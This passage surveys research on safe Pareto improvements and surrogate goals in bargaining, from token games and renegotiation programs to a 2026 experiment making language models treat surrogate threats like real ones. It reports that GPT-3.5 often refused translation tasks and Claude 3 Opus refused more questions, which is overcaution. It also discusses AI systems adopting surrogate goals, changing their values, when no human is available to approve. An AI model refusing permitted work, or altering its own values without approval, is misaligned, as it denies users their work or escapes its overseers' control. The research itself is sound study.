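Oesterheld agreed that in some games, selecting an SPI is no easier than the original problem. But surrogate goals came from thinking about games with terrible threats, and in those games, any SPI that leaves no room for further improvement makes the worst outcome far better for everyone. Oesterheld also argued that the remaining disagreement should not count against SPIs at all, just as failing to cure cancer does not count against the smallpox vaccine.

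### Better than the default, but what about everything else?

Oesterheld later described a different weakness in a post, *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The theory compares an SPI with a default in which the representatives play the true game as they see fit. But a player has other options, and an SPI that improves on the default may not be better than those.

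In the Demand Game, for example, suppose that by default both commissions would demand the desert and go to war, so that the SPI raises each country's payoff from −3 to 1. Aliceland's parliament could instead publicly and irrevocably bind its commission to invade. If Bobbesia then gives up the desert, Aliceland gets 2. The theorems about SPIs give Aliceland no reason to prefer the SPI to this commitment, because the commitment is not part of the default.

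One solution Oesterheld discussed is "decision factorization", which splits the choice into two steps. According to the post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, the surrogate goal has to come first and any decision about further commitments afterwards. Aliceland could then have both the SPI and its commitment. If the two countries first agree to treat a quarrel between their leaders as a war, and Aliceland then commits to demanding the desert, it sends its leader instead of its army. Aliceland still gets 2 if Bobbesia yields, and gets 1 instead of −3 if Bobbesia has made the same commitment.

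This reply covers only whether to add the SPI to a fixed commitment, so it is open to Kovarik's objection that people may commit themselves to more once the SPI is in place. The order of the steps therefore matters. An agent that already has the surrogate goal loses if somebody carries out a threat against it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But an agent that settles its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, knowing that the goal will soften any clash, has less to fear from asking for too much.

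A more general solution would be to find a change that improves on every strategy the players might have had in mind. Then there would be no need to single out a default.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) constructed such a change in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They also dropped the assumption that players lack probabilities. Each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. This "subjective equilibrium" is a much weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, because the beliefs may be wrong and the two programs may therefore be incompatible.

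In their Scheduling Game, two people leave it to AI assistants to arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same slot:

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2's program probably chooses Slot 2 unless her program is "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. Her best choice is then "always Slot 1". If Player 2 has the corresponding belief about her, he submits "always Slot 2", and the two never meet, even though they can read each other's programs.

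A renegotiation program is built around the program that the player would otherwise have submitted, which becomes its default program. It also contains a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It works in four steps:

1. Check whether the other player's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
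3. Apply both players' rules to that outcome. If the rules give the same replacement, play the corresponding action.
4. If the rules give different replacements, play the action that the default program would have played in step 2.

The default programs "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" produce a mismatch at step 2. If both rules replace mismatches with Slot 3, the players meet in Slot 3 and get 1 each.

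Player 1 has a reason to replace any program she might submit with a renegotiation program built around it. If the two players' renegotiation rules agree, she gets at least as much as the default programs would have given her. If they don't, she gets the same as before, provided that the other program does not punish her for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain nobody will punish the offer. They find this plausible because, when no renegotiation takes place, her new program treats the other player exactly as her old one did. They also assume that players choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

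The comparison holds for any original program, mild or aggressive. A player with an unusually clever commitment can use it as the default program, which is how the construction addresses Oesterheld's gap.

### A floor without agreement on fairness

Renegotiation still fails if the rules differ. If Player 1's rule replaces a mismatch with Slot 1 and Player 2's replaces it with Slot 2, they still miss their meeting, and the SPI selection problem returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm lets each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both players. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

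The players must share a selection rule, much as they would need a common programming language, but they have no reason to disagree about which one. A player who dislikes the rule can narrow her set to steer it towards the outcome she would have sought under another rule.

As a result, each player is sure of getting at least the lowest payoff they receive in any efficient outcome (an outcome is efficient if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it). DiGiovanni and colleagues, following the economist Matthew Rabin, call this pair of lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the Scheduling Game it is 1 for each player. In Chicken it is −1 for each, so neither player does worse than by swerving while the other drives on.

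To reach the floor, Player 1 adds outcomes to her set that raise Player 2's payoff to exactly his minimum. After a mismatch, these outcomes are Slot 3, Slot 1 and any lottery between the two, all of which are worth 1 to Player 2. Player 2 adds Slot 3, Slot 2 and any lottery between them. Both players add Slot 3, so they can settle on it without having agreed on what would be fair.

The outcomes Player 1 adds to her set must depend on Player 2's program. Some versions of Player 2 might have accepted an outcome worth less than 1 to him and more than 1 to her. If she offered Slot 3 to those versions too, the selection rule might choose it and leave her worse off. A conditional set lets her offer Slot 3 only when doing so won't leave her worse off.

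Player 1 could be more generous and add a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player on average. But Player 2 might then remove Slot 1 from his own set to steer the choice towards the coin toss, and she would lose the chance of getting 3. The theory therefore can't guarantee more than the floor. Further rounds of renegotiation may not help either. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe players who both gain in every round but still finish barely above the floor, because each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round and so offers very little.

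The guarantee also requires Player 1 to be certain that Player 2 will not punish her for adding these outcomes to her set, meaning that he will either leave his own set unchanged or add only some of the same outcomes. The argument was that her additions never give him more at her expense, so he has no reason to become tougher.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in that argument. The second algorithm extends the offer to any program of the right form, however greedy. Suppose Player 2 would have accepted Slot 1, because refusing it risked a mismatch and a payoff of 0. Once Player 1 offers Slot 3 as a fallback, he can refuse Slot 1, hold out for Slot 2, and still get 1 if she won't agree. He loses nothing by holding out, but she may get 1 instead of 3. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but players have less reason to hold the belief it requires. The Center on Long-Term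 Risk accepts that the algorithm needs reworking. The likely fix is to withdraw the fallback if Player 2 bargains harder because of it, but no one has yet confirmed formally that this works.

A player who doesn't use SPIs might also demand more from anyone who does, without looking at the details of their program. The assumption about punishment rules this out, but real negotiators often rely on such crude signals. The model also assumes that players know each other's payoffs, commit at the same time and can verify how a program would have responded to a different one. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument still holds if one player commits first, but its researchers have not yet checked this carefully.

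### What they would have demanded otherwise

Kovarik's merchant and Finnveden's greedy program both demand more because a clash has become less harmful. A wary counterpart might therefore take part in an SPI only with players whose demands do not depend on the SPI. The Center's agenda gives two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, a player makes the same demands as if the counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, a player makes the same demands as if they had known, before choosing their demands, that the counterpart would not take part.

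Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a prize, and Alice demands 60% whether or not Bob takes part. Her demand satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence because she chose 60% expecting Bob to take part and would have demanded only 50% had she known he would refuse. If Bob does refuse and demands 45%, their demands together exceed the whole prize, and they suffer the full harm of a conflict that her 50% demand would have avoided.

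Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence if the players choose them independently, because the default program makes the same demands in either case. This and the beliefs about punishment are enough for the results of DiGiovanni and colleagues. Kovarik's merchant also satisfies participation independence, since she orders her caravan to resist whether or not the bandits come armed. Given that order, the bandits gain by using the SPI, which gives them −1 instead of −2. But the merchant violates foreknowledge independence, because if she had known that the bandits would be armed, she would have told the caravan to give in, and the bandits would have received 3.

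Researchers disagree about whether counterparts would insist on foreknowledge independence, and the Center says the precise argument for it is unclear. If counterparts would insist on it, a player who wants a surrogate goal has to adopt it before deciding what to demand, so that whoever sets the demands already fears the surrogate threat.

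## Further commitments, language-model tests and research agendas, 2022 to 2026

Much of the later work on SPIs comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 paper "Foundations of Cooperative AI" sets out a research programme for getting advanced AI agents to cooperate. Such agents may have abilities that people and companies lack, such as reading one another's code. Program equilibrium depends on that ability, and related research examines when both players gain if one can pay to learn the other's strategy in advance. Researchers in both areas look for new equilibria, whereas SPIs are for players who cannot tell which equilibrium they will get.

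Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin and a former visiting scholar at FOCAL, wrote two of the newer papers with Oesterheld. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), Sauerberg studies how interactions involving advanced AI could differ from those game theory traditionally covers. Both papers build on the token game, a device from the 2022 paper.

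### Token games

In a token game, the players or their representatives make symbolic moves, and the players have committed in advance to translate the result into real actions. For example, Alice and Bob could each write X or Y on a slip of paper instead of choosing between DL and RL. The parliaments reward them according to the same table as before and decide separately what the countries will do for each pair of slips. If both write X, which corresponds to a war in the original game, the countries might send their leaders to quarrel and each get a payoff of 1.

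Tokens make an SPI much easier to find because the players can take each surviving outcome separately and look for a lottery over real outcomes that is at least as good for everyone. Each of these problems is a small linear program, and the whole search takes polynomial time, whereas the search without tokens is NP-complete. A strict SPI exists whenever at least one surviving outcome is inefficient.

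SPIs cannot reach some agreements that both players would expect to benefit from. Suppose the default is certain to end in (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the players could have (3, 3) instead. If the two default outcomes are equally likely, each player expects 2 and would prefer a certain 3. But (3, 3) is worse than (4, 0) for Player 1 and worse than (0, 4) for Player 2. Both default outcomes are already efficient, so an SPI has to leave them as they are. To justify moving to (3, 3), the players would have to estimate how likely each default outcome is, and SPIs were designed to avoid relying on such estimates.

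### When someone else picks the game

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* applies the same reasoning to a principal who decides which game other agents will play. In its example, the principal can choose between three versions of Chicken. The first includes an extra, strictly dominated action. The second removes that action, and the third also renames the remaining actions and changes every payoff x to 2x + 4. If the agents would crash in the first version, they would also crash in the third, and the other outcomes correspond in the same way. Since 2x + 4 is greater than x for every payoff in the example, the principal should choose the third version over the first, even with no opinion about who would swerve.

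In this theory, the principal can have any preferences over outcomes, including a wish to favour one agent or to make a profit, and the result is called a safe improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest using the theory to compare sets of rules for markets or votes when each set has several equilibria. Economists usually compare such rules by their best or worst equilibrium.

The paper also shows when players can find every safe improvement by chaining small claims together, the method the 2022 paper used to derive SPIs. Given arbitrary claims about how the outcomes of different games match, chaining can miss improvements that follow only from considering many games at once, and deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. However, most natural assumptions, including the two from 2022, have a structure that rules this out, so repeated chaining finds every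 safe improvement that follows from them, even among infinitely many games.

### Promises that others can check

The plan for the desert works only if each country believes that the other's commission fears a quarrel as much as a war. This is hard to verify when the commission consists of people, and the plan doesn't help players who make their own decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore uses only promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. A court could enforce such promises, or the players could keep them to protect their reputations.

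Their main example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each country can claim the full seaway or only the disputed part, and can make its claim with its navy or by announcement. Claiming the full seaway is strictly dominated, so by default both countries claim only the disputed part. They can improve on this with a token game in which each country privately writes down "navy" or "announce":

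| Moves | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share the disputed part with probability 0.2; otherwise, a coin toss gives one of them the full seaway |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Give the first country the full seaway with probability 2/3, and the second with probability 1/3 |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same with the countries reversed |
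| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Toss a coin between war and sharing the disputed part |

A country that wins the full seaway gets 8 and the other gets −1. Each default payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the default and better in every row. (The workshop version of the paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but the formula gives −4.)

Half of the clashes still end in a real war. Alice and Bob could fear a harmless quarrel because their parliaments had changed their rewards. But here the countries choose for themselves and know what each result is worth to them, so they would bargain differently if a clash did no real damage.

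Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to use certain actions, which they call disarmament. In the seaway dispute, a ban on partial claims would not be an SPI, because the loser would get −1 instead of 0 and each country would lose 100 instead of 10 in a war. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete. In a third setting, players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to act on that information. If all players can do this, they can achieve exactly what they could with the token games of 2022. This setting resembles the renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, which inspired it.

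### Payments, burning and bets

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players also pay one another, destroy some of their own payoff or trade with an outsider. Their game of Asymmetric Chicken shows how payments help:

| Token moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
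| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

In the third row, the players' real moves are the opposite of their token moves. Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves, which gives them 6 and 1. Player 1 then pays 4 units to Player 2, which leaves them with 2 and 5.

The payoffs in the second row total 7, the highest in the game, so neither player can gain there unless the other loses, and both payoffs have to stay fixed. Player 2 gets 1 in that row, which is neither his best nor his worst payoff. Rescaling his payoffs around 1 would raise some and lower others, so none of them can change. Player 1 gets 6, her best payoff, so all her other payoffs can rise towards it. In the third row, Player 2 must keep his 5 and the total cannot exceed 7, so Player 1's payoff can rise from 1 to at most 2. That is one fifth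 of the way to 6, and her remaining payoffs also move one fifth of the way to 6.

Only Player 1 gains, and the crash becomes only slightly less bad. The drivers still have to crash about 88% of the time to bring the total in the first row to −15. But the game has no dominated actions, and for such games earlier methods allowed only an agreement on a single fixed result.

Burning payoff helps in a few games where one player's payoffs can rise only if the other's rise too. In one of the paper's games, an efficient outcome again fixes all of Player 2's payoffs, and an SPI has to improve an outcome worth (4, 0) for Player 1 alone. The players can do this by taking an outcome worth 5 to each and having Player 2 destroy his 5, which leaves (5, 0). When ordinary token games offer no SPI in a two-player game, burning can benefit only one of the players.

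Neither method works in the symmetric version of Chicken, where the payoffs are (5, 1), (1, 5), (3, 3) and (−9, −9). Every outcome except the crash already gives the highest total payoff, 6. The players can still sell a security to an outside bettor. If both make the token move "dare", they avoid the crash but pay the bettor 24, so each ends up with −9, as if they had crashed. Otherwise they pay nothing. If the bettor expects each player to dare one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and each player receives a third up front, whatever happens later.

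Only the bettor needs to estimate probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the scheme works in nearly every game whose surviving outcomes have different totals, provided that some bettor thinks a bad outcome is possible. Because the bettor profits when the players clash, the bettor must have no influence over them. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, and they must not learn the price until they have played, since they could infer from it how others expect the game to go. They must also be able to afford the payout, which is doubtful when the original crash would have killed them.

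### How often an SPI exists

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3×3 to 9×9 (350,000 in all), drawing each payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. In the table, "altered rewards" means the 2022 method of changing what the representatives want. The average gain is the rise in the players' combined payoff under the best SPI, treating all surviving outcomes as equally likely. The last column covers only games in which the players prefer different SPIs. It shows how much a player gains under the other's favourite SPI, as a share of her largest possible gain.

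| Method | SPI exists | Both players can gain | Average gain | Share left to the player who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 | 14% |
| One fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 | 10% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 | 15% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 | 14% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 | 9% |
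| Altered rewards | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 | 46% |
| Altered rewards with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 | 7% |

Token games with payments produce an SPI far more often than any other kind of commitment, but in 71% of those cases only one player can gain. If both players have to gain, token games with payments produce an SPI only slightly more often than altered rewards with payments. A player who gains nothing has no positive reason to sign, even if signing would not make her worse off.

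Payments also make the SPI selection problem harder, because the players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. The players disagree about the best SPI in 7.4% of games when they can make payments, but in only 0.2% with altered rewards alone. Oesterheld had argued that a player who accepts whatever SPI the other demands can still gain a lot. In these games, she would get less than a tenth of her best possible gain if payments were allowed, and nearly half with altered rewards alone. But Oesterheld was thinking of games with terrible threats, and there are none in these games because their payoffs are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

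The rates rise by 11% to 54% in relative terms if representatives also avoid any action that a random mixture of other actions strictly dominates.

### A surrogate goal for language models

The theory assumes that representatives treat isomorphic games alike, so a representative with a surrogate goal should respond to a threat against the surrogate exactly as it would to the original threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could be made to do this. They knew of no earlier experiment on SPIs. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models it names, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024.

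The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. In one of the 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model decides whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it does.

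They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the default ones.
3. A program runs the model three times in separate contexts. The first run detects whether the text contains a surrogate threat, the second translates any such threat into its default version, and the third responds to the translation.
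4. The same program uses a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Before testing, the researchers had to write longer prompts to get a sensible baseline. Without them, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

Fine-tuning matched the default responses best, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The researchers measured the gap as the mean squared difference between the probabilities of giving in, so a score of 0.001 means a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning worked better on a model's own earlier answers than on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

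The three-step method did best on side effects. A model with this surrogate goal should not, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with a little over 5 for the simple prompt when the model reasoned before answering, about 9 for fine-tuned models, and more than 10 for the simple prompt without reasoning. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4 showed no such drop. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on those tests.

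The separate contexts explain most of this. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and responds as usual. If it finds one, the responding model receives only the translated threat, with no mention of the surrogate goal. If the context showed that the original threat was harmless to the user, the model might be less likely to give in, and the surrogate goal would then stop working. With perfect detection and translation, responses to surrogate threats would match responses to the equivalent real threats by construction.

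The experiment covered only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide which threat to make or whether to believe that the surrogate goal was real. Each surrogate threat also had an obvious default version, and the model could only give in or refuse. If the model could also run advertisements to counter threatened rumours, the matching response to a threat to burn money would be unclear. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would also test the system when no exact match exists.

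### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk made SPIs one of its two main research agendas in 2026. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, and concentrates on how people or earlier systems might prevent this. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center points out that the developers could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask.

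Early decisions could also remove the other side's reason to take part, for example if an AI commits to its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal.

The agenda has three parts. The first is to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand what an SPI is, or are overconfident about unsettled questions in the theory. The second is to research when agents would choose to take part, including the independence conditions, and to develop a case to AI companies for keeping SPIs possible where the burden is small. The third is to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. The Center recognises that its advice could backfire, for example by making AI systems delay commitments that would have supported an SPI.

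In April 2026 the Center reported from informal experience that current models were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial context". It added that they helped with some tasks, and that the number of these might soon grow quickly. To track this, it is building a benchmark that asks models to find and repair errors in claims about SPIs and to reproduce its unpublished results. In November, DiGiovanni (2026) again argued in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* that advanced AI systems will probably be better placed than people to implement SPIs, so the priority for the coming year is to make sure that they still can.
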